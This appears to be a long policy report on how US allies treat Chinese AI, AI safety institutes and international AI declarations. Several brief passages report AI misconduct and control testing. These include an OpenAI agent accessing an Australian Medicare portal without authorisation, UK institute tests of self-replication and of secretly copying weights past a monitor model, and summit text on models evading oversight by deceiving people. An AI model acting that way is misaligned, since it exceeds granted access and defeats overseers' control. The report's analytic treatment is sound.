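| UAE | Ethics principles, 2022; central bank guidance, 2026 | AI that hurts or deceives people | Banks should have suppliers' security reviewed | No general ban listed | No code |
| Brazil | Court and election rules, 2025–26 | Synthetic campaign material, AI in courts | Courts and distributors of such material | No general ban listed | No code |

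"No general ban listed" means the country is not on Surfshark's list, which is incomplete. A government can also discourage Chinese AI less formally. In early 2025, India's finance ministry told its staff to avoid both ChatGPT and DeepSeek for official work. The instruction treats an American supplier and a Chinese one as the same kind of risk, unlike the American account.

### Australia

Australia's *National AI Plan* (2025), from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, covers the economy and public safety, and states at the start that it is distinct from the AI work of the defence, intelligence and law enforcement agencies. Its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, predicts that AI will worsen existing national security risks and create new ones. It assigns the national security agencies to work with partners on emerging threats, including the prospect of artificial general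 intelligence. The chapter calls Australia a "responsible middle-power" and lists the United States among its partners, but doesn't mention China.

The plan placed few requirements on developers. *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* criticised the government for abandoning its previous year's proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI. The government would instead rely on existing law, with a new AI Safety Institute to advise regulators.

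The plan's idea of sovereignty is also fairly relaxed, which suggests that the Australian government cares more about where the computers are than about which friendly country's companies own them. The plan promises GovAI, an Australian-based platform on which agencies can build their own AI tools, but it welcomes data centre investments of A$20 billion by Amazon and A$5 billion by Microsoft, subject to the usual screening of foreign investment.

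Some of the security directions that Australia's Department of Home Affairs issues to federal agencies concern Chinese suppliers. Its *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* lists a direction against TikTok in April 2023, one on foreign ownership and influence in July 2024, and the DeepSeek ban of February 2025. A similar direction later that month required agencies to remove software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company.

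The DeepSeek direction was stricter than the one on TikTok. InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices* reports that a security chief could approve TikTok for any legitimate business reason, whereas only agencies with national security or regulatory functions can seek an exemption for DeepSeek. The direction cited the exposure of DeepSeek's data to "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government that conflict with Australian law", a clear reference to China, which it doesn't name. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, called the approach "country-agnostic", according to SBS's *Chinese AI app DeepSeek banned on all Australian government devices*.

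Burke's description is true of the wording, and the Kaspersky ban gives it some support. But the government handled an American product differently. In February 2026 it ordered agencies to find and update vulnerable Cisco networking systems, without telling them to stop buying from Cisco. The distinction is reasonable, since an update can repair a flaw but can't change whose laws a company must obey, though it depends on Australia trusting American law and the people who apply it.

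In October 2025 the department went further and set a common technology standard with a list of banned products. Cyber Daily quotes its grounds as "foreign interference, espionage and sabotage", which indicates that the government sees a present threat. Under the coding rule, Australia adopts the American account on this measure, although the state governments that allow locally run DeepSeek models weaken that position.

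However, the incident that pushed Australia towards a new AI law involved an American company. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed a government portal for Medicare statistics without authorisation, and OpenAI did not disclose this until September. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that new laws could start in 2027 and that the breach had brought closer scrutiny of technology relations with the United States.

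On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a regulator and legislated standards for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia (Deccan Chronicle, *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal*, 2026). Developers would have to assess risks, report incidents, strengthen their cybersecurity and let outsiders evaluate their models (White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*). The government also plans significant penalties (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

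Albanese's proposal is not yet law. If it passes, Australia will have moved from relying on existing law to binding AI rules in little more than a year, because of what an ally's technology did. The rules would also apply to Chinese developers, but American companies have the most to lose because Chinese ones do less official business in Australia. Australia has not changed its mind about China, and the proposal shows that a government can adopt the American view of Chinese suppliers while rejecting the American view that regulation mainly slows down the US and its allies.

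### Singapore

Singapore has written a good deal about testing AI but requires almost none of it. Its 2024 framework for generative AI proposes a basic set of safety tests and, eventually, a system for accrediting testers. According to Schwab and colleagues, its testing toolkit, AI Verify, is one of the few government products that name specific technical attacks. A 2026 starter kit covers applications built on language models. The risks in these documents include prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text that a model reads.

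The only firm commitment the study found is in Singapore's 2023 National AI Strategy 2.0, in which the government promises to test frontier models itself. AI Verify contains the only provision outside the EU that calls for assessing weapons risks before a model's release, but companies can ignore it. Singapore therefore shares much of the concern about AI systems that Washington voiced in 2023 but requires little of developers, whether American or Chinese.

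AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme, builds a family of models called SEA-LION for Southeast Asian languages. It based several versions on models from Meta and Google. In November 2025 it released one based on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Nine months earlier, several American allies had barred DeepSeek, another Chinese model, from official devices.

One reason to keep several suppliers, according to Tran, is that governments can't yet tell which technologies and rules will prevail, and committing early could lock them into the wrong ones or make their rules incompatible with a partner's. The SEA-LION versions fit this argument and partly meet the test for hedging. Both base models address the same risk, dependence on a foreign model, and neither Washington nor Beijing can recall the weights because Singapore holds them. There is less evidence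 that Singapore gave anything up or intended to hedge. Using Qwen doesn't seem to have hurt its relations with Washington so far, and the developers may have chosen it simply because it handled the region's languages well.

Singapore therefore gets no code, since Washington had not asked other governments to avoid Qwen. That could change quickly, because the American order of October 2026 already treats a service developed using DeepSeek as DeepSeek's own product. If Washington extended that rule to Alibaba, Qwen's developer, and asked its partners to follow, Singapore would have to choose between keeping a public model it had already released and complying with a request from the United States, whose surveillance aircraft it hosts.

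## The mandates of AI safety institutes

To keep its promise to test frontier models itself, Singapore needs a body that can do so. Britain opened the first AI safety institute in November 2023, and most of the American allies discussed so far have since opened or planned one. An institute's mandate lists the dangers its government wants experts to study. The United States rewrote its institute's mandate in June 2025, so if allies follow Washington's view of AI, their institutes' mandates should have changed too.

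### What an institute does

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by Britain's technology department, DSIT, gave the new body three tasks: testing advanced AI systems, researching how to make them safer, and sharing information with companies and other governments. The institute is not a regulator, and it doesn't certify models as safe or decide whether companies may release them. The paper argues that some tests need a government because those tests draw on secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks.

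The institute's work begins with access to models, which leading developers have given it before release, but only voluntarily. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to demand a model. They credit its early access with exposing dozens of vulnerabilities.

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes how the tests work in three areas:

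- **Cyberattacks.** The institute has built more than 80 automated tests, some of them hard enough to need roughly expert skill. Automated tests often miss what a skilled attacker could get out of a model, so specialists also probe it by hand.
- **Crime.** Officials helped write requests for assistance with offences such as embezzlement. Testers reworded them many times and put them to several models, and another model graded each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. This measures whether a model complies, not whether its advice would work.
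- **Loss of control.** Researchers split a dangerous ability, such as a model copying itself across the internet, into smaller ones and test each on mock websites and networks. One task checks whether a model can secretly copy out a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without a second model noticing.

The institute publishes some of its findings. Its first report on trends in frontier AI found early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only in controlled experiments, and no model spontaneously behaved harmfully, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

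Other findings go directly to ministers. Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). By then the government had moved the institute into the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister.

### The American change

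The American institute was part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that the centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", look for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems, and represent American interests abroad against burdensome regulation. CAISI also became the AI industry's main contact in the government, according to NIST (2025).

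This changed the centre's work as well as its name. The focus on demonstrable risks gave loss of control a lower priority, because it was largely a prediction in mid-2025, although the words "such as" left the centre some room to work on it. The remit also directed the centre to investigate a rival country's products because of their origin. It gave technical staff diplomatic work too, including opposing the kind of law that the EU had just passed.

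CAISI's assessments of Chinese models followed the new remit. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, it measured censorship as well as hacking and software skills. It found the model highly censored in Chinese and relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Measuring censorship is reasonable if the danger is foreign influence, but censorship has little to do with whether a model could help someone attack a power station.

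In April 2026 the centre hired a director and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. By August members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its assessments. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said the government had asked it to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Critics fear that the White House will mute its findings. Others hope for more money, since it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. In June a House committee had voted to establish the centre in law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

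### Whether other governments followed

Governments agreed in Seoul in 2024 to cooperate through AI safety institutes but left each country to decide what its own should do, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network*. The resulting mandates differ considerably.

| Government | Body | Where it sits | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI Safety Institute; CAISI from June 2025; renamed again in 2026 | Commerce Department | None |
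| Britain | AI Safety Institute, 2023; AI Security Institute from February 2025 | Cabinet Office | None |
| EU | AI Office, 2024 | European Commission | Enforces the AI Act and can fine developers |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | A government IT agency | None |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | A state research institute | None; a ministry enforces the AI Basic Act |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | A university research centre | None |
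| Canada | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Industry department | None |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute, announced 2025 | Industry department | None; it advises regulators |
| India | AI Safety Institute, announced 2025 | A network of universities and other partners | None |

Budgets vary too. The British institute has roughly $80 million a year, if the Associated Press comparison is right. Canada gave its institute CA$50 million over five years, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, which works out to a little less a year than the American centre receives.

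Australia used the word "safety" in the name of the institute it announced in late 2025, after the United States and Britain had both dropped the word from theirs. It could easily have picked another name, which suggests it was not anxious to echo the American account. The word "security" in an institute's name is also weak evidence that a country is following that account. France created a national institute for AI evaluation and *sécurité*, which can mean either safety or security, in January 2025, two weeks before Britain's change.

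An institute's legal basis matters more than its name because it affects how easily officials can change the mandate. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick remade the American institute by issuing a statement, but a European commissioner could not do the same to the AI Office, whose duties come from the AI Act. South Korea's AI Basic Act also provides for its institute, which can study loss of control over AI even though the act omits that risk.

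### Britain's new name and its old work

Of the allies, Britain made the change most like the American one, but four months earlier. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The new name reflected its focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change," Kyle said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

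That was mostly true. The founding paper of 2023 had already covered both safety and security, and its four priorities for testing were misuse by criminals and other attackers, harm to society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of control. In 2025 Kyle dropped bias and freedom of speech from the institute's work and added a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute's later research agenda still includes other social questions, such as AI that manipulates people.

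Loss of control also remained part of the AI Security Institute's work. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. Within weeks the institute was recruiting for two teams to counter loss of control. A year later a junior minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that the institute was studying whether models could evade human control. It was also helping to distribute up to £27 million for research on making AI systems behave as intended. In September 2026 the institute advertised for more staff for this work in *Control Red Team*.

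Britain and the United States both renamed their AI safety institutes, but the new names alone don't show how differently their mandates changed. The British government made marginal changes to its institute's work, while the US government changed its institute's purpose.

### Testing Chinese models

In his letter, Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Taken literally, this applies equally to American and Chinese models. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute published results for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it had chosen because they might be the best open-weight models at hacking. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so an institute that selects models only by capability will still test many Chinese ones. Testing Chinese models is therefore weak evidence that a government shares the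 American view of China.

The same month, British and American testers jointly examined Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two main tests. One used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never took full control of its target, whereas the strongest models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. The other was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack once in ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

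The simulated network had no active defenders, so these results overstate what either country's models could do to a well-run company. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so the results do not show how well the American safeguards would have worked.

This technical comparison did not discuss censorship or foreign influence, and a government could use it to support several policies by arguing that China is behind, or that anyone will soon be able to download a model that will help with hacking. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) drew a third conclusion, that Britain should not follow any tighter American restrictions on Chinese AI, because a ban would most hurt British companies that cannot afford the leading American models. It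 recommended that Britain instead use the institute's technical reputation to bring attention back to safety.

### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. India was not a founding member. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that suggest ways to reduce harm from advanced AI and help governments understand its risks. The network also admitted other government offices, so Australia could join a year before announcing an institute.

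For that first meeting, American, British and Singaporean testers had run a trial joint test of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. They found that apparently minor choices of method could change the results. If two institutes get different scores for the same model, ministers can't tell whether the model or the test is responsible, so common methods are useful even when governments disagree about policy.

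In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations*. *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) described the change as part of a trend. The United States was still a member, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025). The Trump administration probably found it easier to stay in a group devoted to measurement than in one devoted to safety, although the members attributed the change to the pace of AI development and their long-term priorities.

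The network kept working under its new name. It met again in Seoul and produced a document on good testing practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. Its continued work fits the theory of bureaucratic networks, but the group cannot make a developer hand over a model.

China has never belonged to it, and Chinese bodies run their own tests. In July 2025 CAICT, a research academy under China's industry ministry, published results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, the company behind GLM. It rated nine of them medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, which adds that CAICT has anonymised most of the results it reports. The two systems of testing cover some of the same subjects and even some of the same models, but a government would struggle to compare their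 findings.

Governments have also signed bilateral agreements. The American and British institutes agreed in April 2024 to run joint tests and share the data they use for them. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), Singapore signed an agreement with Britain that November, and Canada did so in June 2025. The Canadian agreement also covered the developer Cohere. These agreements give the British institute links to other middle powers that don't involve the United States. The links can't replace access to American models, however, because none of those middle powers has a frontier developer.

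### Three explanations of the British change

Kyle announced the new name a few days after Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit declaration. The timing and the decision to drop work on bias, a subject the Trump administration disliked, suggest that Britain was following Washington. But Lutnick had not yet written his remit, and Britain did not adopt it when it appeared. British testers kept studying loss of control, and Kyle did not ask them to campaign against foreign regulation.

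Britain may instead have changed the name to protect its access to American developers, on which the institute depends. The government announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day as the new name and said it wanted similar agreements with other companies. But the partnership was mostly about using AI in public services, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to continue the company's work with the institute. There is no sign that the companies had asked the government to drop the word "safety". If ministers changed the name to protect access, they were probably more worried about the White House than about the developers.

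In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already withheld one model, Mythos 5.1. This was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). An American official explained the request by saying "they're American companies". *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) also reports that the stated aim was to secure American systems first.

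Two months earlier the two governments had tested a Chinese model together. Neither their 2024 agreement nor the institute's new name protected its access to American models. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Even a brief interruption matters, because an institute that loses access to closed American models can still download open-weight Chinese ones. If the interruption lasted, British ministers would receive more and more evidence about the dangers of Chinese models and less about American ones, even if no one had decided to adopt the American account.

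The third explanation, a domestic security agenda, best accounts for the change in the institute's work. The main addition was a team with the Home Office, set up while the government was making it illegal to own AI tools optimised for producing images of child sexual abuse. Kyle said the new name matched what the public expected of such a body. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start, which the founding paper partly supports. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* criticised the change as a turn towards defence and national security, which is also a claim about British priorities. The institute kept the new name after the prime minister changed.

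Washington's influence probably explains the timing and some of the wording of Britain's changes better than it explains the institute's work. Only private records from early 2025 could show whether ministers would have renamed the institute if Trump had lost the election. Under the coding rule, Britain diluted the American account because it adopted the language of security and helped test Chinese models but kept the research that Lutnick's remit had pushed aside. The other governments receive no code for their mandates because Washington does not appear to have asked for changes.

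## Declarations on AI safety and military AI

In November 2023, Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the dangers of advanced AI. The United States, China or both refused to sign several later texts, so middle powers had to decide whether to sign without them.

Almost none of these texts is legally binding, and a government loses no exports by signing one, so under the coding rule a signature counts only as words. Governments also sign texts while disagreeing about their subject. In September 2026 the G20, including China, backed an American accord on light regulation of AI. Earlier that week, an account linked to China's state broadcaster had accused Washington of using safety boundaries to assert control over the technology, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord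 with G20 members* (2026).

A signature means more if the text contains specific commitments or if a great power has refused to sign. A missing signature is harder to interpret, because the government may have objected, been delayed by legal review, or sent nobody to the meeting.

### Four AI summits

| Summit | Signatories | United States | China | What the text says about catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
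| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | Names "severe" risks and promises work on thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | Refused | Signed | Praises the earlier summits and adds nothing |
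| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 at first, 91 later | Signed | Signed | A general line on secure and robust AI |

The Bletchley Declaration said that harm from AI could be deliberate or unintentional, and that people might lose control of models whose aims did not match human intentions. Its signatories included Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Indonesia as well as American allies. James Cleverly, then Britain's foreign secretary, said that a summit of only "Euro-Atlantic and China" would "miss stuff", according to Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*.

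The Seoul statement was the most specific of the four. Ministers named two severe risks, that a model might help a terrorist group obtain chemical or biological weapons, and that it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself. They also promised to work out the thresholds at which such risks would become too serious to accept, in time for the Paris summit. China attended but did not sign. India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the UAE signed anyway, and Beijing does not seem to have held it against them.

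The Paris statement set no thresholds. It focused on wider access to AI, sustainability and work, and on safety it mostly commended what the Bletchley and Seoul summits had done. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the Paris summit a missed opportunity. Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, France, Germany and China signed the statement, although the United States had refused.

The United States and China again signed the same text in New Delhi, as did Britain and Russia (ThePrint, 2026). The declaration has seven pillars, most of them about sharing the benefits of AI, but no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) welcomed the summit as a decisive shift away from "theoretical hazards". China signed although TIME described it as "all but absent" from the event.

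The number of signatories grew after the summit closed. Daily Sabah gives 86 countries and two international organisations, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 91 signatories in all. The total has roughly tripled since Bletchley, while the passage on catastrophic risk has shrunk to almost nothing. The increase is partly because Britain invited a small group and India invited nearly everyone, but the American signature suggests that the weaker wording also mattered. The United States had already rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control" of AI, as quoted in Deccan Herald's *PM Modi goes against Donald Trump's stand, seeks global governance for AI*, and it evidently saw no such effort in the New Delhi text.

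### Britain's refusal in Paris

The British government said it agreed with much of the Paris statement but objected that the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with the harder questions of national security. Downing Street denied that it was following the United States.

Britain's objection was reasonable in itself, and people who wanted stronger action on safety also complained that the statement was vague. Three days later the government renamed its institute to stress security, which is at least consistent with its stated reason. The other common explanation is that Britain did not want to break with President Trump's new administration. One Labour MP told the *Guardian* that the country had little choice, and that American companies might stop working with the institute if Britain seemed too keen on restrictions.

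Britain's official explanation for not signing the Paris declaration was the text's vagueness about governance and security. A year later, Britain signed the New Delhi declaration, although that text committed nobody to anything. The obvious difference is that the United States had also signed. The comparison is imperfect, because the New Delhi declaration has a pillar on secure and trusted AI (Bhavsar, 2026, *AI Impact Summit 2026*), and a government may find it easier to sign a text that nearly everyone else has signed. Still, it is some evidence that the official explanation is incomplete.

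A general habit of following Washington doesn't explain Britain's record either. Two weeks before the New Delhi summit, Britain signed a declaration on military AI that the United States had refused to sign. Britain most likely declined to sign the Paris declaration because ministers mildly disliked the text and, more importantly, wanted to avoid a quarrel with a US administration that was three weeks old.

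### Responsible military AI

The United States initially sponsored international norms on military AI. In February 2023 the State Department launched a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. Under the declaration, governments should test systems throughout their life, keep the ability to switch off any that behave in unintended ways, and have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses. More than 50 states had endorsed it by late 2024, including most American allies but not China or Russia. Allies that endorsed it were agreeing with Washington about safety, so their endorsements are weak evidence of what they would do alone.

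The conferences on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are a better test because two middle powers, the Netherlands and South Korea, started them. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singaporean research school RSIS, compares the three texts so far. More than 50 states, including the United States and China, endorsed the "Call to Action" in The Hague in 2023. More than 60 endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024, including the United States but not China. Neither country endorsed the "Pathways to Action" in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that China did not endorse the 2023 text either, which appears to be an error.

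The A Coruña text sets out 20 principles. Dawn reports that they call for human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, robust testing, and sharing of information about national oversight by governments "where consistent with national security". The principles are not legally binding. RSIS notes that the text left out three of the five main recommendations from the commission REAIM had set up to advise it. The three were a binding agreement to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a central network of experts.

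Only 35 of the 85 states at the conference signed the declaration on the day. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports delegates saying that tension between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about where it would lead, had made some governments hesitate. This is a small sign that governments thought even a non-binding signature might have drawbacks. Others were just slow to sign. RSIS counted 40 signatories three weeks later, and *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists 45.

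The list includes 24 of the 31 NATO members other than the United States, along with Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines. The seven missing NATO members are Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia. Poland and the three Baltic states border Russian territory and depend heavily on American protection, so their absence is consistent with a fear that the United States would abandon them.

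But Finland and Norway also border Russia, and both signed. A government that expects to fight Russia may also want to avoid limits on weapons it could need, whatever Washington thinks. Ukraine is already fighting Russia and signed, which weakens that explanation too. The pattern is only suggestive, because there are just seven cases and the governments gave no public reasons.

The list also fits poorly with the expectation that partners are freer than allies. India, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Brazil are not on it, although Singapore and Kenya are. India has its own reason to stay out. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Action Treaty* (2024) names it among the countries investing heavily in autonomous weapons, together with China, Iran, Israel and Turkey.

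### Votes at the United Nations

General Assembly resolutions don't bind states either, but the UN publishes which states opposed or abstained, so a refusal is easier to see than a missing signature. The table lists the five texts since 2025 that the United States refused while most of its allies had to decide for themselves. The three UN votes took place on 1 December 2025, and their counts come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

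| Text | Support | China | Allies that stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 signatories | Signed | Britain |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining | Abstained | Poland and Turkey abstained |
| UN resolution on military AI | 167 for, 5 against, 5 abstaining | Did not oppose | No NATO member opposed or abstained |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command | 118 for, 9 against, 44 abstaining | Abstained | Britain and France opposed; others abstained |
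| A Coruña declaration, 2026 | 45 signatories | Did not sign | Seven NATO members |

The change in voting on the first two UN resolutions came from the United States. In December 2024, the resolution on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, passed by 166 votes to three, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it, and the United States joined them a year later.

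The United States also reversed its position on military AI, voting for the UN resolution in 2024 and against it in 2025. The American delegation said the text risked creating "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Most allies kept their position, so their 2025 votes are better evidence that they would not follow the United States to a new one than that they had decided to resist the United States.

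According to RSIS, the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the military AI resolution and brought it back after the United States had turned against it. In 2026 the UN adopted it for a third year, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026), a South Korean government report. Both governments took on the diplomatic work of sponsorship while they wanted things from Washington. Seoul, for example, wanted to keep the waivers for its chip factories in China. Of the declarations and votes, this is probably the clearest case of American allies choosing a safety position against American wishes. However, the resolution obliged other states only to hold a three-day exchange of views in Geneva.

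Britain and France joined the United States in voting against the nuclear resolution, but their votes are weak evidence of alignment with Washington. The resolution called for humans to keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The three governments had already promised such human control in a joint paper in 2022. Russia and North Korea, which are not US allies, also voted against the resolution. RSIS observes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed it or abstained, and expects such states to reject any outside conditions on their arsenals.

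In another vote, allies sided with the United States for reasons of their own. In November 2026 a UN committee approved a Russian draft on the governance of non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said it departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Japan and Norway also voted against. These governments will support UN work on AI proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea but are much warier of Russian proposals.

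### Talks on a binding treaty

A treaty on autonomous weapons would require much more of states than a resolution does. States are discussing one in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus, so any country can block them. In September 2026, 128 states agreed on a text defining such weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a campaign group accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

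Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed negotiations on binding rules. Belgium was the only NATO member among them. The list understates support, because nearly 100 states had backed negotiations on a legally binding ban, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Still, far fewer allies made the proposal than vote for the resolution every year.

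The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no promise that it would be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Because of the consensus rule, allies can support a treaty in Geneva with little risk of being bound by one soon.

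### How much the departures show

Allies that signed in Paris or A Coruña rejected the American view that international rules for AI are themselves a danger. Under the coding rule, this counts as resistance, but only verbal resistance. None of them visibly gave up trade or lost American support as a result. There is also little public sign that Washington asked its allies not to sign, which weakens the case for calling their signatures resistance.

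These allies were not hedging between the United States and China either. Signing a declaration gives a government nothing to fall back on if Washington withdraws its help, and the A Coruña text did not bring its signatories closer to Beijing, since China had also refused to sign it. Signing a call for restraint fits better with fear of entrapment. It fits at least as well with foreign ministries continuing to support positions they had held for years while the American position changed.

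### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human direction, and called this a "dangerous tipping point". Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

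1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail addresses loss of control, a concern that had nearly vanished from the summit texts after Seoul. To support the proposal, Britain promised another £500 million for testing frontier AI and for defences against cyberattacks, though it did not say how much would go to testing. It also offered other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise.

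Britain has been slower to impose duties at home. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

The government's announcement describes calls with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and a planned call with OpenAI's, but mentions no talks with another head of government. By 5 December no other government appeared to have endorsed the compact publicly, and the compact had no agreed text. The institute is due to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

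Britain has some possible supporters. At the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg, which President Trump boycotted, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact on AI and said that humans must remain responsible for decisions. Trump and Xi had discussed guardrails ten days before Burnham spoke.

By contrast, the G20's most recent agreement, the "Carolina Principles" that ministers adopted in September 2026, discourages governments from creating new AI regulators, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*. All members backed the principles, including Britain. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026), which ministers also agreed, presents AI mainly as a source of productivity and growth.

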